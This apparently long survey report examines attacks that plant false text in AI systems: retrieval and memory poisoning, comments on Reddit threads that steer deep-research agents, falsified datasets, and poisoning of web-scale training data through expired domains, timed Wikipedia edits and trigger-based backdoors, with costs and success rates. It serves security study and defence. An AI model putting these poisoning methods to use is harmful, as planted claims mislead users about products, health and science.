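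- **Curated collections.** A hospital's treatment guidelines or a publisher's legal database accepts text from few people. An attacker would need an insider or a break-in.

Some agents also store notes from their conversations, so an organization may be accepting text from strangers without having decided to. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which someone with no access to an agent's memory plants false records in it just by talking to the agent. The agent stored the records in 98.2% of attempts, and the attacks on later users succeeded 76.8% of the time on average.

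Laboratory retrieval rates probably overstate how often live web search would retrieve planted content. The experiments rank documents only by how well their text matches the question, whereas a search engine can also use links and a site's reputation. Attackers can partly avoid these ranking barriers by adding text to pages that research agents already read.

### Knowing the question

Whether the attacker knows the exact question matters less. Zou and colleagues planted their texts and then had GPT-4 reword the target questions. With PaLM 2, the black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

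Sung and colleagues tested how many of a question's words an attacker needs to include in a planted text. They took 162 long questions, each with at least eight distinctive words, and planted five texts per question containing only some of those words. With two randomly chosen words, a planted text reached the hybrid system's top ten for 39.5% of the questions. With four, the figure was 89.5%. Their collection was small, and the same words might match many more documents on the web.

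The evidence is mixed on whether rewriting users' questions protects assistants from planted documents. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work in which agents still found well-designed planted documents after rewriting the query. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that attacks were less effective in conversations where the system rewrote each question using the earlier messages. Rewriting may weaken an attack less when the planted text is aimed at a topic than when it is copied from a single question.

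Attackers can also target questions whose wording is easy to predict. Customers of a software company will ask how to reset a password in much the same words, which an attacker can guess without seeing any query logs.

### Why a tiny share of the collection means little

Papers on these attacks often stress how little of the collection the attacker controls. Five texts among the 2.7 million in Natural Questions are about 0.0002% of the total. This percentage is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because almost none of the other texts would compete to be retrieved for the question.

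Zou and colleagues also attacked a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, eight times as large as the Natural Questions collection. With the same five texts, the success rate on the same questions barely changed (95% instead of 97%). In tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, adding correct texts on the target questions had a far greater effect than this increase in collection size.

Controlling a larger share of the collection does not necessarily help either. In one of Sung and colleagues' tests, five texts aimed at one question made up 0.14% of the collection, and at least one of them reached the top ten for 82% of questions. When the researchers planted five texts for every question at once, planted texts made up 31% of the collection. The extra texts were about other questions, and the rate for texts aimed at the question being asked was 81%.

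Cost is better estimated from the number of texts needed per question and the work each one takes. PoisonedRAG's passages needed only a few calls to a language model. *Poisoned Playbooks (2026)*, a study of attacks on AI security agents, reports 30–60 minutes of work for each planted technical write-up, or $10–20 per document at $20 an hour. At that rate, planting one document for each of 100 questions would cost $1,000–2,000, and planting five for each would cost $5,000–10,000. Those 500 documents would still be only 0.02% of the Natural Questions collection. These estimates exclude anything the attacker has to pay for access.

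## Adding text to pages that research agents already read

An attacker can take advantage of a popular Reddit thread's existing search ranking by commenting on it. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested how much this helps.

Running many differently worded searches may protect deep-research agents from manipulation less than one might expect. In one study, those searches often led back to the same few pages, including some where anyone with an account could add text.

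### How often the same page comes back

The researchers gave 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions form 11 clusters on topics such as cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch in Detroit. User-generated content made up 17–23% of the URLs that the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit.

An attacker choosing a page to alter wants one that many of a cluster's questions lead to. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a recurrence score:

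recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieved the page ÷ all questions in the cluster

Suppose people ask ten questions about weedy lawns. An agent retrieves one gardening thread for six of them, a second thread for five and the weedkiller's own website for one. The recurrence scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, so the first thread is the best place for a comment about the weedkiller. If the agent retrieved both threads for four of the questions, commenting on both would reach seven questions (6 + 5 − 4).

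The score covers only retrieval, so not every report based on a page with the comment will name the weedkiller.

In runs without planted text, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1. STORM retrieved 163 UGC pages for at least two questions each in the same cluster, Co-STORM retrieved 54, and OmniThink retrieved 40. The agents shared some of these pages, but not most. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 in common out of 181, even though they share much of their code and all three agents used the same search service.

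The clusters are also narrower than their topics suggest. Each starts from one to three questions, and seven of the 11 start from only one. A language model then wrote ten rewordings of each question. A high score therefore mainly shows that a page keeps appearing when a question is reworded, not that one thread would reach people who ask different questions about the same topic.

### Altering the search results instead of the web

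To avoid posting anything on the live web, the researchers placed their own software, GeoStorm, between each agent and the search service. Whenever the search returned a page they had chosen, GeoStorm added the planted text to what the agent received. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged.

Each cluster had its own invented product, service or restaurant, whose name served as a marker. These names appeared in reports only when the agent had received the planted text. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the results may not apply to current models.

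The simulated attacker also knew more than a real one would. Zhang and colleagues gave the questions in the cluster to the model that wrote the planted text, even though they stress that an attacker does not need to know how users will phrase their questions. They also picked the target pages from the agents' own searches on those questions. A real attacker would have to guess the questions and find the pages with an ordinary search engine.

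### Results for snippets and whole threads

Reddit blocks the simple page requests that these agents make, so the agents normally see only the search engine's snippet of a thread. In the main test, the researchers added about 13 words to the snippets of either one page or up to three pages per cluster. In another test, they took whole Reddit threads from an archive and added about 130 words to the end of up to three of them. A typical thread had about 1,000 words.

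| Agent | Where the text was | Exposure | Report cited the page | Report named the product | Named it once exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One snippet | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM | Three snippets | 66.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Co-STORM | Three threads | 35.7% | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| STORM | One snippet | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM | Three snippets | 87.5% | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
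| STORM | Three threads | 75.6% | 41.7% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink | One snippet | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink | Three snippets | 78.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| OmniThink | Three threads | 61.7% | 46.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

The paper's abstract makes the attack look more successful than this because its 38–51% repetition rate for a single snippet covers only the runs where exposure occurred. Across all runs, the rate was 22–37%. The abstract also gives 30–53% for "poisoning an entire subreddit". Those figures match the test on three threads and again cover only runs with exposure; the rate across all runs was 18–31%.

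Even the lower figures leave some questions out. Each agent had 176 questions, but the percentages in the one-snippet test fit totals of 127 runs for Co-STORM, 143 for STORM and about 61 for OmniThink. The researchers apparently counted only questions for which they had a recurring page to alter. If the attack had failed on all the others, it would have succeeded on about 22% of all 176 questions for Co-STORM, 30% for STORM and 7% for OmniThink.

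STORM retrieved the most pages, about 28 per question compared with 12 for Co-STORM and six for OmniThink, and had the highest exposure rate. Each extra search gives an agent another chance to retrieve the altered page.

When the agents retrieved whole threads, the planted text made up only 0.5% to 4% of what they retrieved. Agents exposed to it repeated it less often than they did with three snippets, by 9 to 12 percentage points. Co-STORM's exposure also fell by nearly half, perhaps because the archive contains only Reddit threads, which left the researchers fewer pages to choose from.

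The researchers also altered the snippets of every page from a chosen subreddit or similar community. STORM then named the invented product in 51.4% of runs, its highest rate. OmniThink received the planted text in 86.4% of runs but named the product in 20.0%, about the same as when they altered one page. Because OmniThink keeps only the best-matching passages, receiving more planted text did not necessarily pass more of it to the model.

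### Length and topic

One complete sentence of planted text was enough to make the agents name the invented service, and 13 words is close to the minimum. The researchers tested different lengths in the cluster on cancelling service with the internet provider Xfinity. With about eight words, the agents named the service in 15–43% of the runs in which they were exposed to the text. With 13 words, they did so in 50–72%. At about 21 words, the rate was 100% for Co-STORM, 89% for STORM and 50% for OmniThink, and longer texts did no better.

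The topic mattered at least as much. When given text about an invented roadside-assistance company, Co-STORM named it in 67% of runs and STORM in 100%. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% and 0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown towing firm fits into a list of local options, while an unknown coin looks out of place in financial advice. Each rate comes from a small number of runs, so the exact values are unreliable.

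The agents rarely encountered the planted text in the clusters on supplements for building muscle and losing weight, because few UGC pages recurred there. The vacuum-cleaner cluster is harder to explain. OmniThink had retrieved the same video for every question in the earlier runs, yet it never received planted text in that cluster during the attack. Search results may have changed in between. If so, agents may stop retrieving a page after an attacker picks it but before the comment is posted.

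### Questions about obscure supplements

The team later ran a separate test on supplements after a forum about them reported manipulation. It collected Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take particular compounds, mostly experimental peptides and drugs that some people take to try to live longer. It then used a language model to rewrite the posts as 460 questions for a research agent. Altering a single page could make the agents' reports recommend an invented compound 10% of the time.

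This rate is lower than in the main test, but a false recommendation here could lead someone to take an unknown substance. The rate is also higher than the results for muscle and weight loss would suggest. There is little formal evidence on the compounds in the new test, so a search for one may find mostly personal accounts. The questions also began as Reddit posts, so Reddit threads probably matched them more closely than they would match questions from the general public.

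"Recommend" may be too strong for some of these reports. The example the researchers print says that some dissatisfied users switched to the invented compound and got better results. A reader could easily take that as advice, but the agent presented it as other people's experience.

### Commercial agents

Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research. Both search the web from their companies' own servers, so outsiders cannot alter the results before they reach the model. The only alternative was to post false text on real pages, which they considered unethical.

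They instead gave both agents the 176 questions and counted the citations:

| Agent | Citations | Citations to UGC | UGC pages cited for two or more questions in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 748 | 3 (0.4%) | 0 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 5,157 | 623 (12.1%) | 102 |

Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity in its answers to 19 questions. OpenAI's agent mostly cited established media, government sites and companies' own product pages. An attacker with a Reddit account would therefore have many more chances to plant a claim in Gemini's sources than in those of OpenAI's agent, though nobody has measured how often Gemini would repeat it.

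Citations show only part of what an agent reads. OpenAI's agent may have retrieved Reddit threads without citing them, and planted text in those threads could still have influenced its searches or wording. The figures also apply only to the versions tested, OpenAI's o4-mini model and a December 2025 preview of Gemini's agent, and not to ordinary ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis of more than four billion citations in which Reddit was the most-cited domain across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity.

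### Planted datasets

Someone who uploads a new file to GitHub or Kaggle may benefit from the trust researchers place in such repositories, but does not inherit an existing page's search ranking. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether AI scientific research agents would find falsified datasets and accept them as real.

The researchers took real datasets on five topics and changed them to support a false conclusion. For example, a dataset on hiring discrimination ended in 2021, so they added invented studies from later years. They also wrote misleading descriptions to go with the data. Each topic had two versions with opposite conclusions, and they made only one available at a time.

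They tested Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). All three models are far stronger than GPT-4o-mini. Each agent received a research question that did not mention any dataset. Each question had three wordings and five repetitions, for a total of 450 runs.

The agents downloaded the planted dataset in 379 runs (84.2%). The final report contained the false findings without a caveat in 223 runs (49.6% of all runs) and with reservations in another 44. The share without a caveat was 62.0% for Gemini, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex. The direction of the falsehood made no detectable difference.

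The attack failed in the remaining 183 runs. In 71 of them, the agent never downloaded the dataset. Some agents searched for a single word such as "fertility" and got too many results, while others used so many terms that the planted file did not match. In the other 112 runs, the agent downloaded the dataset, but its report did not contain the false findings.

Few of those 112 failures happened because the agent recognized the data as fake. Agents flagged a problem with the planted data in only 27 of all 450 runs, and in 23 of those they attributed it to an honest mistake. In at least 85 of the 112 failures, then, the agent flagged nothing. More often, it set the dataset aside because the data seemed unsuitable for the chosen method or had not been peer-reviewed.

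When the researchers asked for a critical analysis instead of giving a one-sentence request, the share of runs with a false conclusion fell from 61.3% to 26.7%. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to agents not retrieving the dataset. Retrieval seems to have played a smaller role, since by their own figures it fell only from 90.7% to 76.7%. That change alone would have left false conclusions in about 52% of runs. Most of the improvement came after the download, even though the agents were hardly more likely to flag the data.

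In some runs, the agents made the planted data look more credible than its description did. One falsely stated that the study behind it had been preregistered. Others found the real dataset but accepted the planted description's criticism of it, and questioned the real data instead of the planted data.

The 84.2% retrieval rate may be higher than it would be on the open web. To keep the false data private, the researchers built a search tool that covered four repositories, including their own hidden files, and told the agents to use it before searching elsewhere. When they checked some runs without that instruction, agents still looked for datasets, but that does not show how often they would have found the planted one.

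### Misleading documents

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and added whole documents arguing for these conclusions to the collection that research agents searched. One document described a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program, with invented accuracy figures and a survey of its users.

They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. Without planted documents, no report endorsed its task's false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports did. The average was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five, so more documents added little. Reports counted only if they endorsed the conclusion, which is a stricter test than checking whether an invented name appears.

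With up to three documents available, the agents retrieved at least one in 72–98% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. After retrieving one, they adopted its conclusion 51–81% of the time. On average across the six agent-model combinations, the agents retrieved none of the documents in 8.5% of tasks, and retrieved at least one but did not adopt the conclusion in 30.5%.

Timing made the largest difference. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in its first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared just before it wrote the report. After early exposure, the agent apparently had a chance to find better evidence in later searches. The order of results within a search hardly mattered.

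These averages come from documents that looked like academic papers from prestigious institutions. An attacker can imitate the format but cannot easily publish on a leading university's website. Documents that read like social media posts averaged 37.5%, which is probably closer to what a forum comment could achieve.

The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research by supplying the documents as local files with web search on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of tasks with one document and 54% with three. When the three documents came from obscure sources, the rate was 8%. These results show how Gemini treats documents it is given, but not whether it would find them on the web.

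Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five language models with web search had judged misleading. One of those models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, still adopted 60–65% of the false conclusions when it ran inside the agents. It could evidently identify the falsehoods when asked to check a document, but did not do so reliably while researching something else.

### Not finding the text or not using it

The three experiments can be divided at the same point:

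| Test | Agent never received the text | Received it without full success | Repeated or adopted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One snippet, Co-STORM | 39.4% | 29.9% | 30.7% |
| One snippet, STORM | 23.8% | 39.1% | 37.1% |
| One snippet, OmniThink | 42.6% | 35.7% | 21.7% |
| Planted datasets | 15.8% | 34.7% | 49.6% |
| Misleading documents | 8.5% | 30.5% | 61.0% |

The middle column includes the 44 dataset runs in which the agent reported the false findings with reservations. The outcomes in the last column range from naming a product to endorsing a conclusion, so the column does not rank the attacks.

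Attacks on Co-STORM and OmniThink failed mainly because the agents did not find the planted text. With STORM and in the other two experiments, most failures happened after the text had reached the agent. The agents had not necessarily recognized the text as planted. In the dataset runs they rarely flagged anything, and a report may have left out an invented restaurant because it already had enough restaurants.

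Agents seem to need something to check a planted claim against in order to clearly reject it. When planted write-ups failed to mislead the security agents in *Poisoned Playbooks*, the agents had often read them and found contradicting evidence in a program's source code. A user who asks for a restaurant or supplement recommendation gives the agent no comparable evidence.

### What the simulation leaves out

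In the Cornell test, every planted sentence stayed online. On Reddit, moderators or automatic filters might delete such a sentence within minutes, and the communities that agents cite most may also be the best defended. The Fudan team found that many subreddits restrict newcomers. Some old threads are also closed to new comments.

A surviving comment would also have to appear in the search snippet. GeoStorm added the planted sentence to the snippet automatically. A real search engine would first have to crawl the page again, and by then the thread's rank might have changed. It would then choose a few words for the snippet from a thread that may contain hundreds of comments.

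Some of the target pages were on YouTube and Medium, which count as UGC because anyone can publish there, but an outsider cannot edit someone else's video description or article. An outsider's comment is less likely to appear in a snippet than the page's own text. This matters most for OmniThink and Gemini, because YouTube supplied nearly a third of the UGC that OmniThink retrieved and nearly a third of the UGC that Gemini cited.

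If half of all planted comments survived, and the search engine included the planted sentence in the snippet for 40% of the survivors, Co-STORM's repetition rate of 30.7% would fall to about 6% (0.307 × 0.5 × 0.4). The 50% and 40% figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured either rate for this attack.

The simulation may also understate what a persistent attacker could do. An attacker whose comment disappears can try another thread, which takes only a few more minutes. In the whole-thread test, the planted text always came last, where an agent that trims long pages is most likely to cut it off. A comment that attracted upvotes would sit closer to the top.

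## Planting text in the data that models are trained on

The attacks described so far work only if an assistant finds the planted text while answering a question. Planted text can also affect answers through training, but only if it is online when someone copies the web for training data, passes the developer's filters, and changes the model enough that the effect survives later training.

By 2023, researchers had written hundreds of papers on poisoned training data, but most assumed that an attacker could alter part of a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked how an attacker would get that access and what it would cost, and they described two methods in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

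### Buying expired domains

Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses. The builder of an image dataset may publish hundreds of millions of addresses with a caption for each, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright problems. People who train models on the dataset download the images later, sometimes by years. By then, some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys them can put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who built the list and the people who download from it see different content.

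At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets studied, although the paper's table gives a lower range of 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets were generally easier targets, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it on the day it was released.

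Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also altered a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, was enough to make the model mislabel a chosen picture in six cases out of ten. They looked for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

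This attack changes images but not captions, so it could not plant a sentence about a weedkiller. A text dataset that consisted of a list of addresses would have the same weakness.

### Timing an edit for a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but each copy permanently keeps whatever was on a page when that page was copied. In a frontrunning attack, someone makes a false edit just before this happens, so the edit only has to last until then.

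Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the snapshot software would copy an article. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot, based on these predictions and 18 months of records on how quickly editors undo changes. In other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

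The 6.5% estimate is conservative in one way, because the researchers counted an edit as a failure if it might have come too late. But it doesn't account for rate limits and bans, which would stop anyone from trying this across the whole encyclopedia. An attacker with a single target would need only one edit, which is free, and could try again two weeks later. An attacker doesn't need to time the edit on a page that nobody watches, so Stoner could plausibly argue that his board-game championship had reached training data.

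### Fixes and their adoption

Carlini and colleagues proposed defending against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The downloading software can then discard every image whose hash no longer matches the published one.

The check also discards images that someone has only resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded about 60% of the images still online, almost all of them presumably harmless.

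For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, which would protect an estimated 89.5% of articles if the copying took 24 hours. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. The team estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

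Two older datasets already had hashes, and by the paper's 2024 version the maintainers of six of the ten datasets had added them. The most popular download tool had an option to check the hashes, but checking remained voluntary. The maintainers of LAION-400M kept it voluntary because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three datasets released after the team's warning had no hashes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the paper reports no change to the procedure.

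### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could get text into the Common Crawl portion by posting comments under other people's articles and blog posts.

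They estimated the chance that a comment ends up in the corpus in three steps. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. When the researchers inserted test comments into stored copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the software that reduces a page to plain text. The filters used for Dolma 3 then kept 5.5% of those pages. Rules about length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8%, a language filter passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying the three steps gives the probability of inclusion for a page chosen at random:

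0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, but 0.13% follows from their measurements. They then ask how many pages an attacker would have to try to get 250 documents into the corpus, a number that was sufficient in a well-known experiment on hidden triggers:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

Most of those attempts would cost almost nothing, because software can skip the 96.6% of pages that have nowhere to comment. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)). At the $1.08 per post that the Fudan team paid a GEO seller, these would cost about $6,800, and automated posting might be much cheaper.

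Getting the comments posted would be harder than the calculation implies. The 3.4% includes all pages with a comment section, but only about 23% of those pages let people post without an account, according to the team's breakdown by platform. An attacker limited to those pages would have to search roughly 820,000 pages to find enough of them. Spam filters and moderators would also delete some comments, and the team did not measure how many because it posted nothing on real sites.

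The filters evaluate whole pages, so a single comment hardly affects the result. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Having a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds to get past the filters did not make them significantly more likely to survive. An attacker would therefore gain more by choosing pages that are likely to pass than by polishing the text.

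Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of the corpus. But an attacker would have to post on every page in the crawl that accepts comments to affect that much of it.

### Why adverts fail and what rewriting removes

Buying adverts may be an easier way to place text on thousands of sites, but that text seems unlikely to end up in training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text adverts. Advertising networks fill the slots only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the adverts appeared inside a separate embedded page, which text extraction does not read. A few slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser.

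Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This is a much better defence against hidden triggers than against ordinary false statements, because a faithful paraphrase keeps a page's claims. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, random characters survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents and a trigger phrase in 6.7%, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%.

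### What 250 documents did

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

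The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Researchers had previously described such attacks by the percentage of training data an attacker controls, which made large models look safer than they are.

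The result does not show that 250 web pages can teach a model a false claim. The trigger appeared nowhere else in the data, so no clean document taught the model a different response to it. A false claim about a familiar subject, such as that Texas is smaller than California, would compete with many pages that state or imply the opposite, and a larger web corpus contains more of those pages. The number of documents needed to teach a false claim could therefore rise with the size of the corpus, even if the number needed for a trigger stays constant.

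Writing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than answering varied questions as if a false claim were true. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

Hardly any other page mentions an invented product or championship, so it falls somewhere between a trigger and a claim about Texas. Planting it might take fewer documents than planting a claim that contradicts common knowledge, but the backdoor experiment did not measure this.

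The estimate of 190,000 attempts also doesn't account for document length. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens for all 250. The comments in the test by Graf and colleagues averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only about 12,500 tokens, a thirtieth as much text. Gibberish would also have to survive any rewriting. The 190,000 attempts would therefore get 250 comments into a corpus, but those comments might have no effect on a model.

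### Planted beliefs in models trained from scratch

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models to favour chosen answers without a trigger. The models had up to seven billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from invented chats where an assistant always favoured the same side of each comparison. Fifty comparisons were between competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 were factual, with the false answer always favoured. After chatbot training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers on both kinds of question. The researchers tested which of two prepared answers a model rated as more probable, so a model that leaned towards a false answer would not necessarily have written it.

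Planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, which is 100 million tokens, or at least a million for each comparison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested smaller shares only with a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, which still worked at 0.001%. They consider 0.1% achievable because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of their source corpus and an attacker might alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. But that would require a timed edit to every article in English Wikipedia.

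Graf and colleagues repeated the test with smaller models and one brand comparison at a time. They measured how much more often a model preferred the planted brand than a clean model of the same size did, before and after instruction tuning. In this stage of training, a model learns from example conversations to answer as a chatbot. The table gives the increase in percentage points for two amounts of planted text:

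| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.001% planted, after tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the largest model, tuning removed most of the effect, and planting a hundred times more text barely changed what remained. The remaining two or three points could be noise, because the test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of brands. The planted text in these results was also laid out as a chat transcript, which a filter could easily catch. When the planted text read like an ordinary exchange without labels, the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed no remaining effect after tuning (−0.3 points).

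The two teams therefore disagree about how well planted preferences survive. The reason could be that Graf and colleagues used different tuning data, or that their largest model was much smaller than that of Zhang, Rando and colleagues. The amount of text does not explain the difference, because Graf and colleagues used up to 52 million tokens on a single comparison in their largest model. Commercial developers tune their models far more heavily than either team did, which may weaken planted preferences further.

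The figures from Graf and colleagues also allow a rough check on whether the number of planted documents or their share of the corpus matters more. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% planted text was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference rose by 9.5 points before tuning. A 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% planted text was trained on about 280,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. The second corpus was 11 times as large, yet a similar amount of planted text had a similar effect. For these claims, the amount seems to have mattered more than the share, as with the backdoor. But larger models may learn more from each document, and few pages directly contradict a statement that one carmaker's seats are more comfortable than another's.

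Even the smallest share in the table would take a large campaign. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the corpus. With that share planted, the model's preference after tuning rose by 2.3 points.

### Planted beliefs in finished models

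Training from scratch is expensive, so other researchers give an existing model some extra training on false documents. These documents are far more concentrated in the extra training than they would be in a web corpus, and the results are best read as showing what helps a model retain a false claim.

Estimates of how many documents it takes to make a model believe a false fact vary widely. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically believed a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, and implausible facts needed more. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model with eight billion parameters believed 8% of 40 false facts after one document per fact and 28% after 100, but only 32% after 500.

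Text that contradicts a planted claim also seems to matter. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, trained models on a mixture of true and false statements about the same established facts, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. Even at 50%, they did so only 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. Since the total amount of training was fixed, a higher share of false statements also meant a larger number of them, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of share and number. Still, the results suggest that a well-documented fact would be expensive to overturn.

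*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested misinformation that had circulated on Facebook during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed with other text, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Of its 36 answers, 15 stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with three when the model was trained on corrected posts and one when it was trained on neutral text.

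The passages made up 1.76% of that training, a share that no attacker could reach in a web corpus. The result is more useful as a warning about measurement, because the models often repeated the story of mass arrests without the figure of 183. A researcher who searched only for that number would have missed much of the effect.

A model can also repeat a planted fact without relying on it. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements about several countries' capitals, with 1,000 statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cities. With this method, they got the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Direct questions can therefore overstate how much a planted claim would affect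 a model's other work.

### What happened to the output of poisoning tools

Some opponents of AI already try to spoil training data, and their efforts show what gets into that data outside a laboratory. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of several public tools. One, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors, which site owners can serve to crawlers. Others, such as Nepenthes, are "tarpits" that waste crawlers' time by trapping them in endless computer-generated pages.

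The researchers found eight public addresses that people on Reddit had described as serving such material, then searched for them in Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026. Three of the addresses appeared there, with 704 captures of 564 different documents. Of those documents, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. All three addresses belonged to the tools' own developers. One independent site that served Poison Fountain's output did not appear in the archives. These projects had therefore added very little to Common Crawl.

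To see what filters would remove, the team reproduced the procedures behind three well-known text corpora. The table shows how much of each kind of material passed:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Tarpit pages generated for the test | 0–6.7% | 3.6–3.8% | 0–2.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed two of the three filters more often than ordinary web pages did, partly because many ordinary pages are not in English. A public filter for program code accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code.

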